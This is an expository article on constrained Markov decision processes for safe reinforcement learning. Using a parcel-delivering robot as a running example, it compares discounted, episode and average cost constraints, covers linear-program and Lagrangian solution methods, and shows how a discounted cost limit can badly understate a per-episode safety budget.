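# Constrained Markov decision processes: discounted, average and episode costs, and how discounting misstates a safety budget

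## Markov decision processes, costs and budgets

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of a sequence of decisions whose outcomes depend partly on chance. Operations researchers developed it in the 1950s, and it is now the usual starting point for reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to act in ways that earn a numerical reward. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds one or more costs, each with a limit, and the program must earn as much reward as it can without exceeding any limit. Researchers in safe reinforcement learning use the costs for events that should stay rare, such as collisions, and the reward for the task itself.

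A limit on cost needs a rule for how costs add up over time. People usually state safety limits as a total per trip or per shift, or as a long-run rate. Much of the theory and many of the algorithms instead apply the limit to a discounted sum, in which later costs count for less.

We can illustrate the model with a small wheeled robot that carries parcels across a room and should avoid hazardous patches of floor. At each time step the robot is in a *state* $s$, which consists of its position and speed and the locations of the hazards and the drop-off point. It picks an *action* $a$, a command to its motors, and moves to a new state $s'$ with probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$, since wheels slip and commands do not always have the intended effect. "Markov" means that these *transition* probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the robot got there. Each step also yields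 a *reward* $r(s,a)$, here 1 for each parcel the robot delivers and 0 otherwise.

A *policy* $\pi$ is a rule that gives the probability of the robot choosing each action in each state. More general policies can also depend on what happened earlier. An *episode* is one run of $T$ steps, after which somebody resets the room and the robot starts again from a random state. In an ordinary MDP, the aim is to find the policy with the highest expected reward, which is the average over all the slips, random choices and random starts.

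Nothing so far keeps the robot off the hazards, so if the short route to the drop-off point crosses one, the best policy takes that route.

### Why the hazards get a cost of their own

Subtracting $p$ points from the reward for every step in a hazard discourages the robot from entering one, but a robot that maximises the remaining reward can still trade safety for reward. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a collision with a penalty of −100, which an agent may still choose if it expects more reward elsewhere.

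The alternative is to count hazards separately. A cost $c(s,a)$ is 1 on every step the robot spends in a hazard and 0 otherwise, the reward is unchanged, and the designer sets a limit on the cost. Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019), in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposed that the field make this its standard, for two main reasons. First, a designer may know the requirement, say at most 25 hazard steps in an episode, but no formula converts it into a penalty $p$, and the only way to check a guess is to train the agent. If the penalty is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too severe, the agent may fail to learn anything. Second, a fixed trade-off concerns the final policy, but an agent that learns in the real world can also do harm during training.

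The argument about the penalty is the stronger of the two. Harm during training is a real worry, but specifying a constraint does not prevent it either. Ray and colleagues concede that the CMDP framework alone does not describe how to stay within the limit while learning.

A small example shows how awkward a penalty can be. Suppose the designer allows 25 hazard steps per episode and the robot has only two routes. Driving straight across the hazards delivers 30 parcels with 40 hazard steps, while going round delivers 20 parcels with none. With a penalty of $p$ per hazard step, driving straight across is worth $30 - 40p$ points and going round is worth 20. So the robot drives straight across when $p < 0.25$, exceeding the allowance by 15 steps, and goes round when $p > 0.25$, leaving the whole allowance unused.

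If the limit applies to the average over episodes, the best the agent could do is mix the two policies, choosing at random before each episode and driving straight across with probability $25/40 = 0.625$. This gives an average of 25 hazard steps and $0.625 \times 30 + 0.375 \times 20 = 26.25$ parcels per episode. No penalty makes this mixture the only optimal policy. At exactly $p = 0.25$ it is worth 20 points, but so are both pure policies and every other mixture, including those that break the limit.

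The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) makes the general point that maximising reward minus weighted cost is an ordinary MDP, even with the ideal weight. An ordinary MDP always has an optimal policy that never randomises, whereas a CMDP may need one that does. The post contrasts this with Rich Sutton's "reward hypothesis", which holds that maximising a single reward signal can express any goal. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) proves that no reward function that depends only on state and action, and stays the same over time, can express a wider class of problems that includes CMDPs.

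With neural networks, a penalty can fail even more badly. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue against fixed penalties throughout deep learning and give a one-line example. The problem is to minimise $\cos x$ for $x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$ while keeping $\sin x$ at or below some level $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1. The answer is $x = \arcsin \epsilon$, which uses the whole allowance. Suppose we replace the requirement with a penalty and minimise $\cos x + p \sin x$. For $p$ below 1 the minimum is at $\pi/2$, as if there were no requirement. For $p$ above 1 it is at 0, where none of the allowance is used. At $p = 1$ the two ends tie, and every point between them is worse, so no value of $p$ makes the right answer even tie for the minimum.

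When Ramirez and colleagues trained a network to keep at most half of its parameters, a bisection search for the penalty coefficient took seven full training runs to get acceptably close to that limit. A method that works with the constraint itself took one. They also object that penalties make accountability harder, because lowering a penalty relaxes a safety requirement just as surely as raising a limit does, but can pass for routine tuning.

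A better penalty applies only to cost above the limit, and Ramirez and colleagues exempt such classical methods from their criticism. According to *CSPO* (2026), a paper on safe reinforcement learning, some of these penalties recover the constrained solution with a finite coefficient under extra conditions, while smooth ones typically need a coefficient that grows without bound. Large coefficients can make training noisy and policies overcautious.

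Constraints do not suit every requirement. Ramirez and colleagues would leave soft preferences to penalties, and they warn that a model can meet a constraint on its training data and still break it on new data. An older objection is that a constraint only moves the problem of specifying what people want, because somebody still has to write the cost function and a badly written one makes the agent unsafe. Ray and colleagues replied that designers can learn a cost from human judgements, just as they can learn a reward. They also conjectured that a cost would transfer between tasks better than a reward, since a rule against striking people holds whatever the robot is building, but they left the test to future work.

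The main advantage of a constraint over a penalty is that a person can read it. The limit is in the same units as the cost it bounds, so a limit of 25 means 25 hazard steps. Safety requirements also tend to have a level, as Ray and colleagues observe, below which reducing the cost further makes nothing meaningfully safer, and the limit marks that level. These advantages depend on the algorithm adding up the cost in the same way as the person who set the limit.

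### Three ways to add up the cost

Write $c_t$ for the cost at step $t$, counting from 0, and $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ for the expectation when the robot follows policy $\pi$. The *discounted cost* is

$$J_\gamma(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t c_t\right].$$

The *discount factor* $\gamma$ is at least 0 and less than 1. A hazard step at the start counts as 1, one at the next step counts as $\gamma$, one at the step after that counts as $\gamma^2$, and so on. A designer who limits the sum of these weighted steps limits the hazard the robot faces from the start onward, with the near future counting more than the far.

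The weights sum to $1/(1-\gamma)$, so the discounted cost stays finite even for a robot that sits in a hazard forever. This sum is also called the *effective horizon*, because costs within that many steps of the start carry most of the weight. At $\gamma = 0.99$ it is 100 steps, and these carry about 63% of the total weight. Multiplying the discounted cost by $1-\gamma$ gives the *normalised discounted cost*, which is on the scale of a cost per step, so a robot that never leaves the hazard has a normalised cost of 1.

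The *episode cost* has no weights and a definite end:

$$J_T(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} c_t\right].$$

Here the designer wants to know the average number of hazard steps per episode. A hazard step just before the end counts as much as one at the beginning.

For a robot that runs without end, a plain total would usually grow for ever, and the natural measure is the *average cost*,

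$$\bar{J}(\pi) = \lim_{N \to \infty} \frac{1}{N}\, \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{N-1} c_t\right].$$

With costs of 0 and 1 this is the share of its time that the robot spends in hazards over the long run.

Whichever measure the designer picks, it sorts policies into those that respect the limits and those that do not. With $k$ costs and a limit $d_i$ on each, the *feasible set* is

$$\Pi_C = \{\pi : J_{c_i}(\pi) \le d_i,\ i = 1, \dots, k\},$$

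where $J_{c_i}$ is the chosen measure for the $i$-th cost. Solving a CMDP means finding the policy in this set that earns the most reward. The formula looks the same under all three measures, but the sets behind it can differ, so to call a policy feasible is to say nothing definite until one names the measure.

The theory covers discounted, total and expected average costs, which have separate chapters in the standard reference, Eitan Altman's *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999), according to Routledge's contents list. Work on safe reinforcement learning leans towards discounted costs. In *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) count a limit on the expected discounted sum of costs among the most popular formulations, and they place well-known algorithms such as constrained policy optimization (CPO) and reward-constrained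 policy optimization (RCPO) under it. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still defines its safety constraint this way.

Wachi and colleagues attribute the popularity of the discounted cost constraint to convenience. The cost then has the same mathematical form as the reward, and if the two share a discount factor, the value of "reward plus $\lambda$ times cost" is the value of the reward plus $\lambda$ times the value of the cost. A method for estimating one value therefore also works for the other. Undiscounted sums can be combined in the same way. Convenience is a good reason to treat cost like reward, but it doesn't show that harm late in an episode matters less than harm early on.

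### The running example

From here on, the examples use the same numbers, most of them from Ray and colleagues' experiments in Safety Gym, their collection of simulated robot tasks. Every episode lasts $T = 1{,}000$ steps. The cost of a step is 1 if the robot does something unsafe and 0 otherwise. The *budget*, the total cost that the designer allows in an episode, is 25. This is a rate of $25/1{,}000 = 0.025$, or one unsafe step in every forty. The discount factor is $\gamma = 0.99$, a common setting in reinforcement learning, which gives an effective horizon of 100 steps, a tenth of the episode.

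A limit on an expected sum permits some unsafe steps. Wachi and colleagues list a far stricter rule, under which the cost of every step must, with probability 1, not exceed a threshold. With a threshold of 0, the robot could never touch a hazard. A limit on an expected sum also lets some episodes exceed the budget. The coin-tossing robot, for example, has 40 hazard steps in five episodes out of eight. A budget that must hold in every episode calls for other methods.

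The budget may also differ from the number the algorithm uses. The *limit* is the number the algorithm compares with its own measure of cost, which for many algorithms is the discounted cost. If the robot's discounted cost is under the limit, does it follow that the robot spends no more than 25 steps of an episode in hazards, or no more than 2.5% of its time if it runs forever?

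## How a constrained Markov decision process is solved

The answer depends on where and when the robot runs into hazards, so it helps to write discounted and average costs in the same form, as the standard method of solving a CMDP does.

The usual method for solving an ordinary MDP is *dynamic programming*, which finds the best action in each state by working back from the values of the states that can follow it. It relies on Richard Bellman's *principle of optimality*, under which an optimal policy is also optimal from every state it leads to. A limit on cost can break this principle, because how much hazard the robot can accept in one place depends on how much it meets elsewhere. Saldi (2018), in *Finite-State Approximations to Discounted and Average Cost Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, warns that many methods for ordinary MDPs therefore do not work for constrained ones. According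 to Varagapriya (2025), in *Transition Uncertainties in Constrained Markov Decision Models*, the typical replacement is a *linear program*, which maximises a weighted sum of unknowns subject to equations and inequalities that also use only weighted sums of those unknowns.

Linear programs for MDPs date back to 1960, when Alan Manne used an inventory problem to show that they could find the best long-run policy. In 1979 Hordijk and Kallenberg showed that a single linear program can solve any finite MDP with average costs, even when the process can end up in separate parts of the model and cannot move between them. In 1988 Borkar treated the problem as one of convex geometry, an approach that extends beyond finite models and suits problems with several costs. Altman's 1999 book brought together the theory of CMDPs.

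### Occupancy measures and the linear program

The unknowns in the linear program are shares of time. A policy's *occupancy measure* $\nu(s,a)$ is the share of its time that the robot spends in state $s$ taking action $a$. It has a discounted form and a long-run form:

$$\nu_\gamma(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t \Pr\nolimits_\pi(s_t = s, a_t = a), \qquad \bar\nu(s,a) = \lim_{N\to\infty}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\Pr\nolimits_\pi(s_t = s, a_t = a).$$

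In both forms the shares add up to 1. Multiplying each share by the cost of its state and action and adding the results gives the normalised discounted cost for discounted shares and the average cost for long-run shares. Replacing $c$ with $r$ gives the corresponding reward.

Only some sets of shares are possible, since a robot can't spend time in a state without getting there. Write $\mu(s')$ for the probability that the robot starts in state $s'$. The shares must then satisfy one *flow equation* for every state $s'$:

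$$\begin{aligned}
\text{discounted:}\quad & \sum_a \nu(s',a) = (1-\gamma)\,\mu(s') + \gamma \sum_{s,a} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\nu(s,a),\\
\text{average:}\quad & \sum_a \nu(s',a) = \sum_{s,a} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\nu(s,a), \qquad \sum_{s,a}\nu(s,a) = 1.
\end{aligned}$$

The left side is the share of time in $s'$. The right side of the discounted equation separates the first step from the rest. The robot starts in $s'$ with probability $\mu(s')$, and step 0 has weight $1-\gamma$. Every later visit to $s'$ follows some state and action one step earlier and has $\gamma$ times that step's weight.

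In the average case the start-state term $(1-\gamma)\mu(s')$ drops out, because a single step is a vanishing share of an endless run. Suppose the robot starts at a dock, leaves at once and never returns. At $\gamma = 0.99$ the dock has a discounted share of 0.01 and a long-run share of 0. The discounted equation can also be read as describing a robot that has a 1% chance at every step of being returned to a random start. The discounted occupancy measure therefore always depends on the start, while the long-run measure does not if every start leads to the same long-run pattern, which only some models guarantee.

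With $K$ costs, and limits $d_i$ that are rates per step, the linear program is

$$\max_{\nu \ge 0}\ \sum_{s,a} r(s,a)\,\nu(s,a) \quad \text{subject to the flow equations and}\quad \sum_{s,a} c_i(s,a)\,\nu(s,a) \le d_i,\quad i = 1,\dots,K.$$

The discounted version assumes that reward and cost use the same discount factor, because otherwise a single set of shares could not give both the discounted reward and the discounted cost. A limit on the raw discounted cost must be multiplied by $1-\gamma$ before it is applied to the cost computed from the shares.

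The solution gives shares of time, but the robot needs a policy. Varagapriya recovers one by dividing each share by the total for its state:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\nu(s,a)}{\sum_{a'}\nu(s,a')}.$$

In states with a total of 0, the policy can choose any action. The result is a *stationary* policy, which depends on the current state but not on the time or earlier events. Stationary policies are sufficient for the discounted problem because, for any policy, even one that uses memory, the formula gives a stationary policy with the same occupancy measure, which therefore has the same reward and cost.

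A room with 100 squares and 5 actions gives 500 unknowns and 100 flow equations, and adding a constraint to this program is easy because it takes only one more line. Chen, Dong and Wang (2021), in *A Primal-Dual Approach to Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, explain that the method is limited in practice because it requires explicit transition probabilities and the program becomes too large to solve when there are many states or actions. A real robot's position and speed are continuous, so it has infinitely many states. Saldi replaces them with the points of a grid and proves, under continuity conditions, that the best value in the grid model approaches the true one as the grid gets finer. But the number of points needed grows quickly with the number of dimensions.

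### Why the best policy may toss a coin

The smallest interesting CMDP has one state and two actions. The risky action has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, and the safe action has a reward and cost of 0. The cost limit is 0.025 per step, the rate in the running example.

With one state, both flow equations simply require the shares of the two actions to add up to 1. If $x$ is the share of the risky action, the program maximises $x$ subject to $x \le 0.025$. So the best policy takes the risky action with probability 2.5% at every step, for a reward of 0.025 per step, or 25 in an episode. The only two deterministic stationary policies are always taking the risky action, which incurs forty times the permitted cost, and never taking it, which gives no reward.

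A robot that can count its steps can also reach 0.025 with a deterministic policy, though not a stationary one. Under the average criterion, taking the risky action on every fortieth step gives the same reward and cost as randomising.

The robot could also randomise only once, before it sets off, taking the risky action at every step with probability 2.5% and never taking it with probability 97.5%. The occupancy measure is again the same, but the number of unsafe steps varies far more between episodes. When the robot randomises at every step, an episode has about 25 unsafe steps, with a standard deviation of about 5. When it randomises once, about one episode in 40 has 1,000 unsafe steps and the rest have none. The two policies have the same expected cost, so any limit on expected cost either allows both or rules out both. Methods that work through occupancy measures can't distinguish them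 either.

The linear program also shows how much randomising a CMDP can require. If the program has a solution, it has one at a corner of the region that the constraints enclose. At a corner, the number of positive unknowns is at most the number of independent equations and limits. For a policy that visits $n$ states under $K$ constraints, this allows at most $n + K$ positive shares in the discounted program. Every visited state needs at least one share for the action the robot takes there, which leaves at most $K$ for additional actions. Three constraints, for example, can require randomising between two actions in each of three states, or among four actions in one state.

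A stationary policy may still choose at random each time the robot returns to the same state, so it can randomise infinitely often. Feinberg and Shwartz (1996), in *Constrained discounted dynamic programming*, describe optimal policies that avoid this by changing over time. The number of constraints then limits how much these policies randomise in any single run.

### Putting a price on cost

The other classical method turns the constraint into a price. Let $J_r(\pi)$ be the policy's reward and $J_c(\pi)$ its cost, both on the scale of a single step, and let $\lambda \ge 0$ be the price of a unit of cost. The *Lagrangian* is

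$$L(\pi,\lambda) = J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\bigl(J_c(\pi) - d\bigr).$$

The weight $\lambda$ on the cost is the *Lagrange multiplier*. Once it is fixed, finding the policy with the highest $L$ means solving an ordinary MDP with the reward $r - \lambda c$, so dynamic programming works again.

Call the highest value $D(\lambda)$. It is never below the best reward that a feasible policy can earn, because a feasible policy pays nothing overall and may receive a credit for the part of the limit it leaves unused. *Strong duality* means that at the right price the two are equal:

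$$\max_{\pi\,:\,J_c(\pi)\le d} J_r(\pi) = \min_{\lambda \ge 0} D(\lambda).$$

In the one-state example, the risky action is worth $1-\lambda$ after subtracting $\lambda$ times its cost, and the safe action is worth 0, so $D(\lambda) = \max(1-\lambda,\,0) + 0.025\lambda$. This falls until $\lambda = 1$ and then rises. Its minimum is 0.025, which equals the reward of the best feasible policy. The minimizing multiplier, $\lambda = 1$, is also the rate at which the best feasible reward increases with the limit, so raising the limit from 0.025 to 0.026 would add 0.001 to the reward.

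It may seem surprising that duality holds, since reward and cost are not linear in a policy's action probabilities. They are linear in the occupancy measure, though, and linear programs have strong duality whenever they are feasible. In the dual of the discounted program, the unknowns are a value $\phi(s)$ for each state and a price $\lambda_i$ for each constraint:

$$\min_{\phi,\,\lambda\ge 0}\ \sum_s \mu(s)\phi(s) + \sum_i \lambda_i d_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad \phi(s) \ge (1-\gamma)\Bigl(r(s,a) - \sum_i \lambda_i c_i(s,a)\Bigr) + \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\phi(s')$$

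for every $s$ and $a$. The inequality is Bellman's equation in relaxed form, with the priced reward in place of the original one.

A policy that solves the priced problem may not solve the constrained one, for the same reason that fixed penalties failed in the parcel example. At $\lambda = 1$ in the one-state example, both actions have a priced value of 0, so a greedy policy, which takes an action with the highest priced value, may pick the risky action every time and incur a cost of 1 against a limit of 0.025. To solve the constrained problem, a policy that is optimal at the best price $\lambda^*$ must also be feasible and satisfy *complementary slackness*, $\lambda^*(J_c(\pi) - d) = 0$, so its cost equals the limit if $\lambda^*$ is above zero.

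Chen and colleagues give an algorithm that handles this difficulty. In each round it improves the policy a little for the current Lagrange multiplier, then raises the multiplier if the cost is above the limit and lowers it if the cost is below. The policies from individual rounds may never converge, so the final policy picks one round at random at the start and follows that round's policy throughout. This averages the occupancy measures; averaging the action probabilities directly would not work, because cost is not linear in them. The division formula can then turn the mixture into a stationary policy. With suitable step sizes, both the excess over the limit and the error in the objective after $n$ rounds shrink at least as fast as $\log n/\sqrt{n}$, up to a constant factor. After any finite number of rounds, the policy may still exceed the limit a little.

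Their proof needs the *Slater condition*, which says that some policy $\tilde\pi$ has a cost strictly below every limit. Its role is to keep the price bounded. With one constraint, $L(\tilde\pi,\lambda^*)$ cannot exceed the optimal reward $J_r^*$, and rearranging gives

$$\lambda^* \le \frac{J_r^* - J_r(\tilde\pi)}{d - J_c(\tilde\pi)}.$$

If $\tilde\pi$ always takes the safe action in the one-state example, the bound on the optimal Lagrange multiplier is $0.025/0.025 = 1$, which is its true value. If the limit is 0 instead, no policy can go below it, so the Slater condition fails. The safe policy is still feasible and strong duality still holds, but every multiplier from 1 upwards is optimal. An algorithm that searches for the multiplier then has no upper bound for its search. This is why methods that must learn an unknown model usually assume the Slater condition as well.

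### When the start state matters

The states the robot can keep reaching determine whether a policy's average cost depends on the starting state. A set of states is *closed* if the robot never leaves it once inside. A state is *transient* if the robot may pass through it but eventually stops coming back. Yu, Baek and Lee (2026), in *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs*, set out the usual four classes of model, each containing the one before it.

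| Class | What the model requires | Can a stationary policy's average cost depend on the start? |
|---|---|---|
| Ergodic | Under every stationary policy the robot can get from any state to any other, and does not return to a state only at multiples of some fixed number of steps | No |
| Unichain | Under every deterministic stationary policy there is a single closed set whose states all lead to one another, perhaps with transient states besides | No |
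| Weakly communicating | Leaving aside states that are transient under every policy, some policy leads from any state to any other | Yes, under some policies |
| Multichain | Nothing: the robot may end up in one of several closed sets with no way between them | Yes, even under the best policy |

Two rooms with an open door between them make a weakly communicating model. The robot can always change rooms, but a policy that never uses the door keeps it in the room where it started. If the door locks behind the robot, the model is multichain.

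The average-cost program above works for the first two classes because every solution of the flow equations is the occupancy measure of some stationary policy. In weakly communicating models, a few solutions on the edge of the region are not the occupancy measure of any stationary policy, and the best solution can be one of them.

Yu and colleagues give an example with two states, which we can picture as a workshop and a parking bay. The robot starts in the bay. It earns 1 for every step it stays in the workshop, and it has to spend at least half of its steps staying in the bay. Moving from one to the other takes a step that counts towards neither. Since staying in the bay takes up at least half the time, the reward can't exceed 0.5 per step. Suppose the robot leaves the bay with a small probability $\varepsilon$ at each step, and leaves the workshop with probability $\varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$.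 It then meets the requirement exactly and earns

$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}.$$

At $\varepsilon = 0.01$ this is about 0.490, and at $\varepsilon = 0.001$ about 0.499. It keeps rising as moves become rarer, but at $\varepsilon = 0$ the robot never leaves the bay and earns nothing. Stationary policies can therefore get arbitrarily close to 0.5 but never reach it, so none of them is best. A policy that keeps track of time can reach 0.5, for instance by alternating between the two places and making each pair of stays longer than the last.

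This contradicts *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes with Constraints* (Chen, Jain and Luo, 2022), which states that weakly communicating models have an optimal stationary policy under a cost constraint. The difference matters little in practice, since a stationary policy can get arbitrarily close to the optimal value. Yu and colleagues also prove that strong duality holds in finite models of this class whenever the problem is feasible. They leave open whether it holds for stationary policies in multichain models.

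### Haviv's example

In a multichain model, even the meaning of the constraint is open to dispute. The best-known example comes from Haviv (1996), in *On constrained Markov decision processes*, and Chong, Miller and Adaska (2011) work through its numbers in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints*. The process starts in state $x$ and moves with equal probability to chain 1 or state $y$. Chain 1 is a closed set of states that pays nothing and where the process spends 20% of its time in bad states. The only decision is in state $y$. Action $a$ leads to chain 2, which pays \$10 a step. Action $b$ leads to chain 3, which pays \$20 a step and where the process spends 10% of its time in bad states. The limit on the expected share of time in bad states is 0.125.

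From $x$, action $b$ gives an expected share of $0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.15$, which exceeds the limit, so the optimal policy takes $a$. If the process had started at $y$, action $b$ would give a share of 0.1, well within the limit, and twice the reward. This violates Bellman's principle, because the policy that is optimal from $x$ is not optimal from $y$, although $x$ leads to $y$.

The average-cost program above also fails here, because its flow equations don't include the start state. Its solution could put all its weight on chain 3 and give a value of \$20 a step, when the best feasible policy from $x$ earns an average of \$5. Programs for the multichain case, such as Hordijk and Kallenberg's, include the start state through a second set of unknowns that record how the process gets from there to the closed sets.

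Chong and colleagues reply that the principle still holds if the limit changes along the way. Chain 1 uses $0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.1$ of the 0.125, which leaves 0.025 for the other half of the probability. The limit at $y$ is therefore $0.025 / 0.5 = 0.05$, and action $a$ is optimal there under that limit. They prove that this works in general, given a policy and a multiplier that satisfy the optimality conditions at the start.

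But they doubt that this would satisfy Haviv, and they strengthen his case with an example of their own. A person wants to limit the expected share of time spent broke to 0.3 and has a 1% chance of winning a lottery. Living carefully after losing leaves 0.1 of the limit unused. Since losing is 99 times as likely as winning, the winner's limit rises to $0.3 + 0.1 \times 99 = 10.2$. A share of time can't exceed 1, so the limit no longer restricts the winner, and the best policy after winning is to squander the money.

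Haviv's remedy was to require every run to meet the limit with probability 1. This prevents the squandering, because a policy is then feasible at the start only if it is feasible in every state it leads to. But in his own example no policy is feasible under this requirement, because half of all runs end up in chain 1 and spend 20% of their time in bad states under any policy. Chong and colleagues suggest limiting only what a decision can affect, with separate limits on chains 2 and 3 and none on chain 1. Action $b$ is then optimal from both $x$ and $y$, but the overall share of time in bad states rises to 0.15, so this gives up the original requirement.

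The same conflict can arise with an episode budget. Suppose the budget is an average of 25 hazard steps per episode, and half of all episodes take place in a cluttered room where the robot can't avoid 40. Episodes in the other, tidy room then have to average no more than 10. If the budget is meant to limit the total harm from a fleet of robots, a robot in the tidy room should be this careful to make up for the harm in the cluttered one. If the budget is a promise to the people in each room, 10 is needlessly strict for the tidy room, and the robot still exceeds 25 in the cluttered room. Bellman's principle doesn't determine which of these the designer meant.

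Dynamic programming can be used again if the state includes the remaining limit. Piunovskiy and Mao (2000), in *Constrained Markovian decision processes*, used dynamic programming to construct optimal policies under limits on total cost. Chow and Pavone (2015), in *A Time Consistent Formulation of Risk Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control*, add the remaining limit to the state for problems with a fixed number of steps. At each step the decision-maker picks an action and a new limit for every state that might come next. When the constraint is on expected cost, the cost of the present step plus the expected new limit must not exceed the current limit. A Bellman equation then holds for the enlarged state. With Haviv's numbers, this method would split the limit of 0.125 into 0.2 for chain 1 and 0.05 for $y$, so the decision-maker would arrive at $y$ with a limit of 0.05 and still take action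 $a$. The method makes decisions consistent over time, but it adds a continuous variable to the state and does not choose the action Haviv thought right.

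## What a discounted cost counts and what it leaves out

A robot can meet a limit on its discounted cost and still exceed its budget many times over. Suppose the designer enters the budget of 25 as the limit on the discounted cost. A robot that is in a hazard with probability 0.25 at every step has a discounted cost of

$$0.25\sum_{t=0}^{999} 0.99^t = 0.25 \times \frac{1-0.99^{1000}}{1-0.99} \approx 24.999,$$

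so it passes. It also averages 250 hazard steps per episode, ten times the budget.

The effective horizon is a tenth of the episode, so the discounted sum of a steady cost is a tenth of its total over the episode. A robot that used its budget evenly, with a hazard probability of 0.025 at every step, would have a discounted cost of 2.5. Lowering the limit to 2.5 would correct the difference in scale only for steady costs.

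Timing matters even more than scale. Suppose the robot is safe for the first half of the episode and in a hazard for the whole of the second half. Its 500 hazard steps have a discounted cost of

$$\sum_{t=500}^{999} 0.99^t = \frac{0.99^{500}-0.99^{1000}}{0.01} \approx 0.65,$$

which is less than that of a single hazard step at the start. The same 500 steps in the first half have a discounted cost of 99.3. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, give a general bound on how much the later part of a run can matter. Applied to costs of at most 1, it shows that everything from step $\tau$ onwards adds at most $\gamma^\tau/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.99$ this falls below 1 at $\tau = 459$, so whatever the robot does in the last 541 steps of an episode adds less than 1 to its discounted cost.

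| Hazard steps in an episode | Episode cost | Discounted cost | Meets a discounted limit of 25? | Within the budget of 25? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first 25 | 25 | 22.2 | Yes | Yes |
| Each step with probability 0.025 | 25 | 2.5 | Yes | Yes |
| The last 25 | 25 | 0.001 | Yes | Yes |
| The first 40 | 40 | 33.1 | No | No |
| Each step with probability 0.25 | 250 | 25.0 | Yes | No |
| The last 500 | 500 | 0.65 | Yes | No |
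| The last 862 | 862 | 24.98 | Yes | No |

An optimiser can exploit discounting by delaying harm. At $\gamma = 0.99$ the weight on a cost halves every $\ln 2/\ln(1/0.99) \approx 69$ steps, so a robot that postpones a hazard step by 69 steps halves that step's contribution to the discounted cost.

Suppose the robot has to work for 500 steps in each of two rooms and delivers parcels at the same rate in both. One room is tidy. The other is cluttered, and the robot is in a hazard on a tenth of its steps there. Whichever room comes first, the robot delivers the same number of parcels and spends 50 steps in hazards, twice the budget. But the discounted cost is 9.9 if it starts in the cluttered room and 0.07 if it leaves that room until last. Only the second order meets the stricter limit of 2.5, and it would do so even if the robot were in a hazard on all 500 steps in the cluttered room.

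The robot gains by postponing a hazard when it can do so without delaying the reward, for example by changing the order of the rooms. If postponing the hazard delays the reward equally and the two share a discount factor, both shrink in the same proportion and the robot gains nothing. In *ACPO*, Agnihotri, Jain and Luo (2024) argue for abandoning discounted safety costs partly because such costs lead the optimiser towards policies that are safe in the short term but not in the long term.

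### How far apart the two sums can be

The errors in the table all go in one direction. No policy in it keeps within the budget and fails the discounted limit, and a short proof shows that none can, as long as costs are never negative. Count any cost after the end of the episode as 0. For every step $t$ from 0 to $T-1$, the weight $\gamma^t$ lies between $\gamma^{T-1}$ and 1. Multiplying by $c_t \ge 0$, adding over the steps and taking expectations gives

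$$\gamma^{T-1} J_T(\pi) \;\le\; J_\gamma(\pi) \;\le\; J_T(\pi).$$

The right-hand inequality means the discounted cost never exceeds the episode cost. A designer who uses the budget as the discounted limit will therefore never reject a policy that stays within the budget, but may accept many that don't.

The left-hand inequality means that the episode cost is at most $\gamma^{-(T-1)}$ times the discounted cost. In the running example this factor is $0.99^{-999}$, or about 23,000. The episode cost reaches this bound only when all of the cost falls on the last step, where one hazard step adds about 0.00004 to the discounted cost.

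If each step costs at most 1, an episode's undiscounted cost can reach about 34 times the limit of 25, far less than 23,000 times. The robot fits the most hazard steps under the limit by putting them all at the end of the episode, where the last 862 just fit. If the cost of a step has no cap, the full factor of 23,000 is possible. A crash on the last step that caused 500,000 units of damage would have a discounted cost of about 22 and would still be within the limit.

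Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use the same inequality to work out how much discounting weakens a different kind of guarantee. They want a robot to get through a whole episode without entering an unsafe state, with probability at least $1-\delta$. Their cost is 1 for an unsafe state and 0 for a safe one, minus a small allowance of $\delta/T$ at every step, and its expected sum must not exceed 0. Without discounting, this constraint ensures the probability they want. With discounting, the chance of an unsafe state is only sure to be at most $\delta\kappa$, where

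$$\kappa = \frac{1-\gamma^T}{T(1-\gamma)\gamma^{T-1}}.$$

In the running example $\kappa$ is about 2,293. If the designer wants 99% of episodes to be free of unsafe states, $\delta = 0.01$ and the bound on the probability of failure is about 23, which guarantees nothing because a probability can't exceed 1. A better proof wouldn't help much, because a robot can meet the constraint and still enter an unsafe state in every episode. If it does so only on the last step, its discounted count is 0.00004, well below the 0.001 that the discounted allowances add up to.

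Mestres and colleagues still discount in their experiments because they found that a discount factor below 1, together with a smoothed version of the cost, worked better in practice. They note that a smaller allowance restores the full guarantee but makes the constraint more conservative.

Discounting does no harm if the cost limit is zero. The inequality above shows that if either of the two sums is 0, the other is too. *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves the equivalent result for runs without a fixed end. If costs are never negative, the discounted cost from a state is 0 exactly when the policy never incurs any cost from there. However, a learning algorithm has only an estimate of the discounted cost, which makes 0.00004 hard to distinguish from 0.

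*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a similar result about reaching a safe base without passing through unsafe states. For a fixed policy, the discounted value of a safe arrival is positive in exactly the states where the undiscounted value is. The discounted value therefore shows whether the robot can get there safely, but not how likely it is to do so. At a discount factor of 0.99, certain arrival after 69 steps has a value of about 0.5, the same as a 50% chance of arriving immediately.

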